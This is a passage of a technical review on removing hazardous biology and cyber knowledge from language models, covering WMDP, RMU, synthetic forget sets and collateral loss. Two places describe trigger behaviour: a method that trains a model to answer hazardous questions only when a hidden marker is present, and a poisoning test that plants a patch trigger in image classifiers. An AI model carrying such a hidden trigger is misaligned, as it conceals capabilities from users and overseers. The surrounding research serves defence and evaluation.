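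The set also has only 122 questions. If the true accuracy is 31%, the measured score would fall within about eight points of it 95% of the time, so a real gap of that size between the private and public sets could go unnoticed. After correcting for guessing, an eight-point gap would mean that the model still knew roughly another tenth of the sensitive answers.

A more serious problem is that the same experts wrote the public and private questions from the same threat models, and the private ones were in the draft benchmark until a reviewer objected. If the papers behind the private questions stayed in the forget set, RMU trained directly on their sources and hardly had to generalise. Even if those papers were absent, the public and private questions probably resemble each other far more than either resembles a working set of instructions. A better test would use hazardous questions written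 by people who had no part in the benchmark, from sources those experts had never seen.

Questions produced by a different process give less encouraging results. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, found the Wikipedia articles nearest to each in meaning, and had a language model write questions about them. They arranged the resulting 352,961 questions by distance from the original topics and used them to test eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy fell most near the target, but even on the closest topics it fell much less than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suspect that the methods suppress particular phrasings without changing the underlying concept.

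Part of this gap may have more ordinary causes. An encyclopedia article on a disease is mostly green knowledge, which a good method should leave alone. The correct answer is also C for 44% of the generated questions. A model that had forgotten everything and always chose C would score 44% on them but only about 25% on an evenly balanced test, so some of the knowledge that appears to survive could be an effect of the uneven answer key. The methods cannot have memorised the WMDP questions, since RMU trains on papers and never sees the questions. Still, the study weakens any inference from the 122 questions to hazardous biology as a whole. Removal could extend easily to more WMDP-style questions and much less well to questions that approach the same topics differently.

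The multiple-choice format adds another uncertainty, because an attacker would ask for an explanation, not a letter. Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and put the biology questions to Qwen2.5-14B again. RMU cut the share of correct answers from 42.7% to 8.4%, but the model almost never refused. It mostly gave wrong answers that could still contain specific procedures, quantities or materials. On the 142 questions whose correct answers would be useful to someone acting on them, at least one of three AI judges found such details in 38.7% of the RMU model's responses, compared with 88.7% of the original model's. Some of those details would be wrong and might mislead an attacker, so the figure overstates the help available. Even so, a model that scores near chance on WMDP can still write something dangerous.

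### The cost to virology

Collateral loss is harmless knowledge or skill that a model loses when developers remove a hazard. RMU's biggest collateral loss was in virology. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory material, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Its accuracy on college biology fell much less, from 68.1% to 63.2%.

RMU was supposed to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B while keeping introductory virology. It cut the model's above-chance accuracy by about 84% on WMDP biology and about 97% on MMLU virology. The virology figure is rough because MMLU has only 166 questions on the subject, but RMU removed virology at least as thoroughly as the hazardous material.

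The choice of retain set is partly responsible. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for the retain set, leaving out any that touched on the hazardous topics. But RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar text tended to teach the model the removed knowledge again, so they used general Wikipedia text instead. This text was meant to preserve ordinary English, but it gave RMU little information about how to separate hazardous virology from medical virology.

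Models also seem to represent the two subjects in similar ways. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B models to refuse hazardous questions, then plotted each question by the model's internal activations. In the plot, 43% of the MMLU virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP biology questions. The plot reduces 5,120 dimensions to two, so it probably exaggerates the overlap. Ronchetti (2026) offers an explanation in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*. A model's early and middle layers represent general features, such as the vocabulary that harmless and hazardous work in a field share, while the difference in purpose emerges mostly in later layers. If this is right, RMU acts on Zephyr-7B in layers where the model has not yet separated the two.

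The same thing can happen with subjects unrelated to weapons. In a test, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, with textbooks as the forget set. Accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics, accuracy on econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. Collateral loss therefore depends on the pair of subjects, and a developer has to measure it for each pair.

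Rinberg and colleagues measured how these losses spread using the ripple effect, $R(x)$, which is the average drop in performance on topics at distance $x$ from the target. For nearly all of the eight methods, $R(x)$ was largest close to the target and shrank with distance, but some methods caused losses even on remote topics. They also ran RMU and one other method on different models, and each method's curve was almost the same across models. This suggests that the spread depends more on the removal method than on the model, so a developer might be able to predict it from someone else's tests.

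### Too far or too near

Li and colleagues decided not to remove chemistry knowledge. They considered their 408 chemistry questions useful for measuring a hazard, but were unsure whether the benefits of removing the knowledge would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. Almost a third of the questions fall in a category called general knowledge, which suggests it was hard to find chemistry that was relevant to weapons but not to much else. The researchers had similar doubts about cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They concluded that the biology set was probably the most useful of the three for removal.

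Their decision reflects a general dilemma. If the proxy is far from the hazard, removing it may leave the hazard in place. If it is near, removing it may take useful science as well. The ripple effect makes this more exact. Suppose that the loss depends only on distance from the proxy and always shrinks as distance grows. Let the hazard lie at distance $h$ and a useful subject at distance $s$. Then

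$$R(h)>R(s)\quad\text{only if}\quad h<s$$

For the method to remove more of the hazard than of the useful subject, the proxy must be closer to the hazard than to the subject. Yellow knowledge is defined only as lying between green and red, so it may not be closer to red, and the people choosing the proxy have a safety reason to stay away from red. On these assumptions, a stronger setting of the same method would not help, because it would remove more of both.

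Real methods can do better than this simple model if they protect some nearby subjects directly. Ronchetti does so by pairing hazardous requests with harmless ones from the same field, such as checking that a software patch works. The method finds the main directions that the model's activations take on the harmless requests and puts them in a matrix $V$, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. It then filters every change to the weights, $\Delta W$, through

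$$P=I-VV^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If an activation $h_b$ from a harmless request lies entirely along those directions, then $Ph_b=0$ and the change has no effect on it. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, 8% of the available dimensions were enough to capture 95% of the variation in harmless activations. In principle, this left plenty of room to remove the hazard.

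The results varied widely. One version of the method cut the rate at which the small model Qwen3.5-4B complied with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no loss on the matched harmless requests. On Gemma-3-4B, the rate fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second version protected the harmless requests almost perfectly but reduced Gemma's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. One explanation is that Gemma uses much of the same internal machinery for those questions as for harmless ones, so fully protecting its harmless answers leaves little that can be removed.

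Lee and colleagues respond to the dilemma by giving up on removal. Their method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences in WMDP's biology papers and continues training the model on them. It then teaches the model to give hazardous answers when the marker is present and to refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP biology fell to 17.9% and its MMLU average stayed at 74.2%, both slightly better than RMU's results. When the questions had no answer options, though, the model still refused 30% of the virology questions. The method also teaches the model more about the hazard, so it suits only a company that never releases the weights and is confident that nobody will steal them.

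### Giving vetted users the unaltered model

Li and colleagues instead propose limiting the damage by keeping two models. The public would use the one without the hazardous knowledge. Approved users, such as virologists, security professionals and people who test models for weaknesses, would use the original under strict conditions. An approved virologist would then lose nothing, and the developer could choose a proxy close to the hazard without worrying as much about removing related scientific knowledge.

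The developer has to decide whom to approve. Li and colleagues compare this to banks' "Know Your Customer" checks, and note that it means verifying people's intentions as well as their identities. Intentions are much harder to check. A university address shows where someone works, but a researcher with a genuine job could still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

Several organisations now run schemes of this kind. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations that want to use its main models for legitimate biology to describe themselves and their planned uses. Those that need its most capable biology model must apply separately. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* lets scientists apply to work with restricted keywords or biological sequences on its platform, and reviews can take up to 30 days. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*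 (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a general approach to such schemes for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Vetting is therefore practical, at least for institutions that can complete an application and wait for a review.

It is less helpful to everyone else. Medical students, school teachers and doctors in small clinics also ask about viruses, and most of them will never apply for special access. They get a worse model, whose score in introductory virology has fallen to 25.9%. A scheme that admits only organisations also excludes independent researchers, including some who look for security flaws in their spare time.

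Vetted access also depends on the developer keeping control of the original model. A company that serves its models over the internet can do this, although it has to protect the original from theft for as long as the scheme runs. A developer that publishes its weights could release the altered model and keep the original on its own servers, but many people choose open models so they can run them privately.

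Vetting who may use the other model helps only when the proxy is too near the hazard. If the proxy was too far from it, the public model still has the dangerous knowledge, and vetting doesn't remove it.

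## Forget data written by a language model from a description

A synthetic forget set is forget data that a language model, usually not the target model (the model that is to lose the knowledge), writes from the name of a subject or a short description of it. The defender only has to name what the target model should forget, whereas proxy data consists of real documents that someone has to find, check and keep secure. Developers can also draw forget data from the target model itself, but that text reflects what the target model has learned about the subject rather than another model's description of it.

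Such text has to be both relevant and harmless, and most experiments have tested only whether it is relevant enough.

### A textbook from a single word

The main experiments come from Zhu and colleagues. Their method starts from a word such as "biosecurity" and generates text with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first lists ten subdomains. For each subdomain and each of four education levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and doctoral), it writes 20 points that a textbook should cover. It then writes five chapters on each of the 800 points. The method splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

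The intermediate steps are meant to vary the text. A model given the same request for a chapter on biosecurity thousands of times would repeat itself, and a repetitive forget set might teach the target model to react to a few stock phrases.

Zhu and colleagues used these textbooks to remove knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter from the models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tried RMU, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). RR turns the model's activations on forget data away from their original direction. ELM trains the model to write about the subject as someone with little knowledge of it would.

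For the two hazards, they compared the textbook with three other forget sets. The expert set was WMDP's own forget data. The keyword set contained 20,000 key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote without the textbook structure. The filtered set contained real documents about biology or computer science from public collections, and it was a weak baseline because those subjects are far broader than the hazards.

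For each combination, they tried many settings of the removal method and reported the average of the three that scored best. The score was based partly on WMDP accuracy. A developer facing a new hazard could create the forget set from only a domain name, but could not choose settings this way without test questions.

### The utility score

Zhu and colleagues combine removal and collateral loss in one number, which they call unlearning utility:

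$$U=-\tfrac{1}{2}S_f+\tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

$S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the removed subject. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA, a test of general trivia. A higher $U$ is better. The weights are equal, so a 10% loss of general ability cancels out the benefit of a 10% fall in accuracy on the removed subject. A developer worried about a pandemic might choose very different weights.

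When Zhu and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity from Mistral, the expert and synthetic sets both lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9%. In both cases $S_f$ is therefore $(30.9-67.5)/67.5$, or −54.2%. The reported change in general ability was −5.2% with the expert set and −9.43% with the synthetic set, so

$$U_{\text{expert}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(54.2)-\tfrac{1}{2}(5.2)=24.5$$

$$U_{\text{synthetic}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(54.2)-\tfrac{1}{2}(9.43)=22.4$$

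The whole difference comes from collateral loss, but the reported losses do not match the test scores printed beside them. Those scores give losses of 3.2% and 3.6%, and utilities of 25.5 and 25.3. The reported expert figure can be reproduced by starting from an MMLU score of 63.8%, which is Llama 3's score before removal, instead of Mistral's 59.6%. Reproducing the synthetic figure requires the same error and a final MMLU score of 51.4%, where the table has 58.4%. If 51.4% is the true score, the synthetic set did more damage and its corrected utility is 23.3. If 58.4% is right, the two sets are practically tied.

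The subjects closest to the hazard also count toward the utility score only as a small part of MMLU. In this experiment, Mistral did better in them after the synthetic set, scoring 66.0% on college biology and 53.6% on college medicine, compared with 60.4% and 44.3% after the expert set. With RR, however, the synthetic set lowered Mistral's scores in both subjects more than the expert set did.

### Results for the two hazards

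The table gives the utilities that Zhu and colleagues report for the expert and textbook sets.

| Model and method | Biology, expert | Biology, textbook | Cyber, expert | Cyber, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
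| Llama 3, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Average | 22.4 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 17.3 |

In biology, the expert set won five of the six comparisons. Recalculating the utilities from the printed scores changes some of the numbers but not which set wins.

The textbook failed most clearly on Llama 3 with RMU. The expert set lowered biology accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the textbook lowered it only to 49.2%. Corrected for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 61% to 4% with the expert set and to 32% with the textbook, so more than half of the knowledge survived the textbook. General ability hardly changed, so the textbook's utility was still 15.5. A developer who looked only at this combined score could mistake a mostly failed removal for a mediocre one.

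The textbook did outperform the simpler alternatives, beating the keyword set in all six biology comparisons and the filtered set in four. The keyword set had no effect on Llama 3 with RMU. On Mistral with RR, the filtered set cut the overall MMLU score from 59.6% to 28.6%, close to the score from guessing, which is roughly what one would expect from a forget set that covers all of biology.

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* describes the textbook as comparable to expert data, which seems generous for biology, and a second team's results make it seem more so. *From Domains to Instances* reports tests of the same textbook set on Llama 3, which started at 71.1% on WMDP biology. With ELM, the expert set lowered this score to 32.2%, but the textbook lowered it only to 60.2%. Another method, OBLIVIATE, gave almost the same result. With RMU, the textbook lowered the score to 33.0%,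 but the model's MMLU score also fell from 63.8% to 45.0%, while the expert set left it at 59.1%.

Zhu and colleagues found that the textbook beat the expert set on Llama 3 with ELM, but the later team found the reverse by a wide margin. Both used the same model, method and forget sets, so the settings probably explain the difference. The later team was promoting its own forget data and may have had less reason to tune the textbook's settings carefully.

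Large differences between models also appear with forget sets made from real text. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reproducing particular songs and books. They used a standard search tool to collect matching text from a training corpus, then used that text as forget data for six models. The number of passages a model could reproduce fell by 43.1% for one model and by 1.0% for another. On average, the models lost slightly more of the works they were supposed to keep than of the works they were supposed to forget. Developers therefore can't assume a forget set that worked on one model will work on another.

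The textbook did better in cybersecurity. Its average utility was higher than the expert set's, but only because the expert set, with RR, lowered Mistral's score on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark from 50.2% to 3.7%. Without that case, the expert set averages 17.6 and the textbook 16.8. Zhu and colleagues also tried a second real dataset, write-ups from hacking competitions. It averaged 4.3, well below the textbook and even the keyword set, so real text written by people with relevant skills does not always make a good forget set.

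Cybersecurity was also an easier test. Mistral initially answered 41.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 46.8%, or only about 22% and 29% after the correction for guessing. Lowering Mistral's score to exactly 25% with no collateral loss would give a utility of 19.9, and several forget sets came close. When there is so little knowledge to remove, the test can't distinguish a good forget set from an adequate one.

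The textbook may have done worse than the expert data in biology partly because the expert set there consisted of the papers the test questions were based on. In cybersecurity, where the expert set had no such advantage, the textbook did about as well.

### Harry Potter again

Researchers can lawfully hold the Harry Potter novels, so they can compare synthetic text directly with the material it replaces. Zhu and colleagues used passages from the novels as the expert set and tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the stories. They report that the textbook performed best in all six comparisons.

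Three of these wins are clear. On Llama 3 with RMU, the novels lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 36.8%, but they also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 75.3% to 20.6%. The textbook lowered accuracy to 26.2% and left GSM8K at 73.3%. On Mistral with ELM, accuracy was 53.9% with the novels and 36.0% with the textbook. The third clear win was on Llama 3 with RR, where the gap was smaller. A likely reason is that most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, as Eldan and Russinovich pointed out, while a textbook about the wizarding world mentions its characters and places far more often.

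The remaining three are hard to interpret because of errors in the published table. For Mistral with RMU, the table lists a 37.9% loss of general ability from the novels, but the printed scores give a loss of about 3.2%. With the smaller loss, the novels' utility would be about 30.3 instead of 13.6, only slightly below the textbook's 31.6. For Mistral with RR and Llama 3 with ELM, the table prints identical test scores for the novels and the textbook but different utilities, which is impossible. In both cases the scores match the novels' utility, so the textbook's real scores are probably missing.

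In a different test, the novels worked better than the synthetic textbook as the forget set. *From Domains to Instances* used a model trained on the books and evaluated it with the MUSE benchmark, which measures whether a method removes the text of the novels while keeping knowledge from a fan encyclopedia. A model retrained without the novels scored 74.5 on the knowledge to be kept. After one removal method, the score was 14.5 with the novels and 9.3 with the synthetic textbook. The novels also did better with two other methods, while the last two methods removed nearly everything with either set.

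This makes sense because a textbook on Harry Potter reads much like a fan encyclopedia. It is good forget data for removing a subject, but poor for removing a text while keeping the subject. Removing weapons knowledge means removing a subject, so the clear wins are the more relevant results, although virology is much harder to separate from everything else than wizards are.

### Variety and relevance

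Zhu and colleagues left out one step of the method at a time to test whether the steps mattered. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the texts in a set overlap, so a lower score means more variety. Utilities are averages over both models and all three removal methods.

| Version | Self-BLEU, biology | Utility, biology | Self-BLEU, cyber | Utility, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
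| Full method | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| Without points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| Also without reader levels | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Also without subdomains | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

Every step made the text more varied, but the variety had little effect in cybersecurity. For Harry Potter, the average utility was 28.1 with the full method and 21.7 with the simplest version, but those averages include the faulty rows.

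In biology the full method was best, but most of its lead comes from Llama 3 with RR, where it scored 21.4 and the simpler versions scored between 4 and 5.3. Without that combination, the full method averages 17.1 and the simplest version 16.0. With RMU, the simplest version beat the full method on both models. The evidence that variety improves removal in general is weak, but variety may protect against an occasional complete failure, which would be valuable to a developer who cannot check the result.

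Zhu and colleagues also expected a relevant forget set to work better. They asked two large language models to choose the passage more relevant to the domain from each pair. The models chose the textbook in most comparisons, including those with the expert biology papers. *From Domains to Instances* measures relevance by the distance in embedding space between a set's text and the domain's name. The biology textbook was also closer than the expert papers by this measure.

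Unlearning with the expert papers still removed more dangerous knowledge. Both tests compare the text with a word, and a passage about biosecurity policy is closer to the word "biosecurity" than a paper on one virus is, even though the paper is closer to the WMDP questions. A forget set's relevance to the name of a hazard is therefore a poor guide to whether it will remove knowledge of that hazard.

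### An accurate writer or a cautious one

If a developer asks a language model to describe a biological weapon, an accurate description would itself be an information hazard. If the model cautiously leaves out the steps, quantities and choices that make the knowledge dangerous, the forget data lacks what most needs to be removed.

The textbook method seems to have produced cautious text. One of the two biology samples that Zhu and colleagues print recommends involving local communities and indigenous peoples in biosecurity policy. The other describes how people in various cultures look after their health, for example by drinking tea. The choice of domain name probably contributed, because biosecurity is the work of preventing outbreaks and the method's prompts don't mention causing them. Two samples are too few to show that the other passages are equally harmless. The whole dataset is public,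 unlike WMDP's biology papers, but the team did not score the text for danger.

This text lowered Mistral's accuracy on WMDP biology as much as the experts' papers did, even though its passages about tea and governance seem very unlikely to have stated the answers. Cautious text can therefore remove some knowledge it does not contain, so the objection is wrong if it means that the text must state each fact for a model to lose it.

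Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) offer a possible explanation in *RepSelect*. They found that when a model reads hazardous biology, the directions in its activations that vary most correspond to broad topic words such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and to common words such as "the". More specific material shows up in directions that vary less. RMU and three other common methods made between 33% and 41% of their measured changes in the 50 most variable directions. If these methods mainly disrupt a broad topic, any text on the topic might be enough to trigger the disruption.

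That would explain how harmless text works, but it would also make the result less valuable. In Llama 3.1, the same 50 directions account for 36% of the variation in activations on harmless text from the same field, so changing them damages ordinary knowledge. Further training on hazardous text also concentrates on these directions, so the removal is easy to reverse. The explanation is untested for synthetic textbooks because Sondej and colleagues did not use one. Their biology forget set contained three paraphrases of the fact behind each of a group of WMDP questions, and they measured forgetting on other questions.

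Sondej and colleagues' forget set is what an accurate writer would produce, and it was safe to hold only because WMDP's questions cover yellow knowledge. They did not compare it with more cautious text, so we can't tell how much the text's accuracy contributed to their results.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of omissions directly, in a much simpler setting, in *Confess What You Know*. They taught a model facts about invented authors, then used gradient ascent to remove only some of the facts about each of 20 authors. The model's average probability for the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for facts in the forget set, from 0.996 to 0.624 for omitted facts about the same authors, and from 0.995 to 0.658 for facts about other authors. The omitted facts fell only slightly more than facts about other authors, so most of their fall was general damage to the model.

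If hazardous knowledge behaves like this, the model will keep whatever a cautious writer leaves out of the forget data. But the facts of a science depend on shared concepts, while an invented author's birthplace is unrelated to the title of their second book. The unlearning methods also differ, since gradient ascent acts on the words of the forget set and RMU acts on activations that many related texts share. The textbook's success on Mistral suggests that forgetting does spread within a real subject, but its failure on Llama 3 suggests that this spread is unreliable.

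Kim and colleagues found a second problem, which affects a knowledgeable writer more than a cautious one. When they added facts that the model had never learned to the forget set, the model had nothing to unlearn, but its weights still changed. The probability of correct answers about other authors ended at 0.412 instead of 0.658. The extra loss was much smaller on a measure of how closely the model's written answers matched the correct ones. An outside writer doesn't know what the target model has learned. *From Domains to Instances* makes the same criticism of the textbook method, and both papers therefore have the target model supply the forget data.

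Even a perfectly accurate description might not make the removal precise. In one experiment, Jha and colleagues gave the unlearning method the exact passages they would later test. The models almost completely stopped reproducing the songs and books they were meant to forget, but they also lost the ability to reproduce many others, and some lost general ability as well. The lack of dangerous text is therefore only one of the defender's obstacles, and using a language model more willing to write it would not remove the others.

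All of the hazard results for synthetic text so far are scores on public WMDP questions. They show that harmless writing can sometimes remove yellow knowledge, but they don't measure whether it removes the more dangerous details that the writer left out. Even with the experts' data, a lower WMDP score doesn't necessarily mean safer answers. *SoSBench* (2025) tested models on hazardous requests from six sciences before and after RMU. Zephyr-7B gave harmful answers to about 90% of the requests before removal and only slightly fewer afterward, with most of the improvement in biology.

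The 122 biology questions that WMDP's experts withheld would be a more direct test. A synthetic textbook does not draw on the papers behind those questions, so if unlearning with it lowered accuracy on the withheld set as much as on the public one, that would be evidence that text from a cautious language model can remove knowledge the text never mentions.

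## How closely forget data must match the real material

Forget text written by a language model can differ from the real material in wording, facts and range of topics. A developer who uses it as a substitute needs to know which of these differences weaken the removal. Researchers have studied this by damaging a complete forget set in a controlled way and measuring how much worse the removal gets.

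Forget data can fall short of the real material in several ways. Its documents may have missing passages, or they may be paraphrases that keep the facts but change the wording. It may also have no documents on whole parts of the subject, or it may be a small random sample drawn from across the subject.

Small samples and missing documents are easy to confuse because both leave out most of the material. Suppose one branch of a subject makes up 5% of its documents. A random sample of 30 documents misses that branch with probability $0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$, and a sample of 60 misses it with probability of about 0.05. A defender who isn't allowed to hold documents from that branch will always miss it, however many other documents they collect.

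### Masked, rewritten and watermarked text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, altered WMDP's biology forget set and used each version to remove knowledge from Zephyr-7B. To imitate missing passages, they masked random tokens in every document. To produce paraphrases, they had the target model rewrite each document without changing its meaning. They also made rewrites with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise text from its own model. A developer who generates forget data with a commercial model may get watermarked text without asking for it.

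They tested RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to give the forget text a lower probability than the original model did. Its forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the trained model's probability falls far below the original's, the loss levels off near zero, so further training lowers the probability only slowly. The loss in gradient ascent doesn't level off this way, so gradient ascent is more likely to wreck the model.

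The table shows the results for RMU.

| Forget data | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original documents | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Rewritten, weak watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Rewritten, strong watermark | 37.6% | 54.6% |

Using the rewritten documents gave slightly better scores than using the originals, but the difference is well within the sampling error of about ±2.6 points. Only the strong watermark made a clear difference. With masking, the results stayed about as good until around 30% of the tokens were missing. Beyond that, removal was weaker and general ability slightly better, as one would expect if the model was losing less of everything.

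NPO also worked with the altered text, but it did more damage even with the original documents, lowering biology accuracy to 26.0% and MMLU to 44.4%. In a separate test on the Harry Potter novels, NPO almost completely stopped a model from reproducing the text, whichever version of the forget set it used. The model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 66.9 to 57.2 with the original text and to 50.7 with the rewritten text. The rewritten text may have done more harm because it resembles the fan encyclopedia whose content the model was meant to retain.

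These results support synthetic forget sets only indirectly. A developer who can't hold the dangerous documents can't paraphrase them either, and a paraphrase keeps facts that text written from a short description may lack.

### Meaning or vocabulary

Wang and colleagues argue that forgetting depends mainly on the core meaning of the forget data, and that masking and rewriting mostly preserve it. They asked a language model to pick out the words in the forget data that mattered most for removing biosecurity knowledge. Rewriting preserved 94.5% of these words, and masking preserved 89.4%. RMU worked about as well on these words alone as on the full documents.

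This last result seems to count against their explanation. A string of technical terms has a topic but contains no factual claims, so if it works as well as the document it came from, RMU may depend more on a subject's vocabulary than on its meaning. The strong watermark result also suggests this. The watermark forced so many unnatural word choices that one printed sample begins "Peptides is like very important for signal thing", yet forget data of this kind still produced 83% of the drop in biology accuracy that the original documents did.

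The masking result may also be less impressive than it looks. Hiding 30% of tokens at random should leave about 70% of the salient words, yet 89.4% survived. Repetition could explain this if a word counts as preserved whenever one copy remains. But the masked passage printed in the paper hides only five of its 86 words. That passage may be just an illustration, or the masking may have been lighter than the stated 30%.

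Wang and colleagues also compared the questions that each model got wrong. The errors after unlearning with each altered forget set overlapped by more than 93% with the errors after using the original set. They take this as a sign that every version removed the same knowledge. But RMU leaves a model producing gibberish on hazardous topics, and if the models all defaulted to the same answer letter, they would miss the same questions regardless of what knowledge had been removed.

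Other experiments suggest that wording matters a great deal, but they vary the wording of the test questions, not of the forget data. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to remove models' knowledge of famous people and then tested for it with several question formats. Gradient ascent reduced the probability of the correct answer by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20% on multiple-choice questions. Training the model to refuse reduced it by 58% on direct questions, which resembled the training examples, but by only 5% on multiple choice. Part of this gap arises because a model that guesses among four options is still right about a quarter of the time. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) similarly reports that, in tests on invented authors, models could still paraphrase the forgotten answers and struggled to forget facts one step of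 reasoning away.

These findings are compatible with the robustness to rewriting, because the wording of the forget data may hardly affect the score on one type of question while the removal still fails on another. A developer who paraphrases the forget set and sees no change in the model's WMDP score has learned little about how the model will respond to a request for an explanation.

### Small samples of the forget set

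A forget set can also work when it is much smaller than usual. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used random samples from WMDP's forget sets to unlearn material from Zephyr-7B. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that has about the same effect as the whole. The table gives their biology results, and those for partial sets are averages over five random samples.

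| Share of forget set | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | NPO, WMDP | NPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 54.1% |
| 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| 100% | 30.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 52.2% |

With RMU, even 1% of the forget set was nearly enough, but the smaller samples needed more passes. RMU normally goes through the forget set once, while the 1% sample needed more than 70 passes. That equals at least 0.7 of a pass through the full set, so the model processed a similar amount of text but saw the same few documents many times. A small sample therefore reduces the work of collecting and checking documents, but saves little computation.

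Pal and colleagues tried three more sophisticated ways of choosing documents, and none was consistently better than picking at random. They also reduced the samples to keywords, and after 300 passes the keywords alone produced most of the effect.

The researchers suspect that the WMDP benchmark is easier than it should be. If many articles in the forget set repeat the same terms, a few can represent the rest, and the coreset effect might be considerably smaller with less similar documents. The effect may therefore reflect WMDP more than hazardous knowledge in general. Small forget sets also had a drawback in some tests, where NPO models that had used them recovered their biology knowledge faster when the researchers later trained them on school mathematics.

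The sampling was random, so any part of the forget set could have been included. This is the main limitation for a defender who cannot hold the most dangerous documents. A closer test would leave out every document on one group of pathogens and then question the model about that group.

### Why incomplete data fails in corrective unlearning

Incomplete data caused much more trouble in corrective unlearning, which repairs a model after someone has corrupted part of its training data and the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. In a poisoning test, they put a small white patch on some training images and gave those images the same label, so the model learned to give that label to any image with the patch. In a confusion test, they swapped labels between two classes, such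 as cats and dogs. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images.

Retraining from scratch without the known poisoned images did not reduce the poison's effect until the developer had found at least 80% of them. In a training set with 500 poisoned images, the 100 or so that remained were enough for the model to learn the same mistake again.

This is consistent with the coreset effect because the two tasks use different retain sets. In corrective unlearning, the bad images that nobody has found stay in the retain set, so the repair keeps training the model on data whose effects it is meant to remove. In the WMDP experiments, the retain set is unrelated text, so it doesn't include the unused hazardous articles. A developer who used the original training corpus as a retain set without first finding all the hazardous documents would have the same problem as Goel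 and colleagues.

The two tasks also measure success in opposite ways. A repaired classifier must recognise a cat with a white patch as a cat, whereas a model that has lost its WMDP knowledge only has to stop giving correct answers. One method Goel and colleagues tested trains the model to give random outputs on the known bad images. It performed poorly because the classifier needed to give correct outputs, but the same behaviour would score close to 25% on WMDP, which would be an excellent result. On medical scans with only two possible labels, a method that pushed the model away from the bad labels did well with few known bad examples, because moving away from the wrong label leaves only the right one.

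The forget data needed also depends on what the developer wants to remove. A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data. It removed the poison when the developer had found only 10% of the bad images, but it failed completely on the swapped labels. In the poisoning test, it also lowered one classifier's accuracy on other images by about nine points. Goel and colleagues found that the poison depended disproportionately on a few weights, while the confusion between classes was spread over many. By analogy, a small sample might be enough to remove a hazard that depends on a few distinctive parts of a model, but too little for one that draws on much of the model's ordinary chemistry knowledge.

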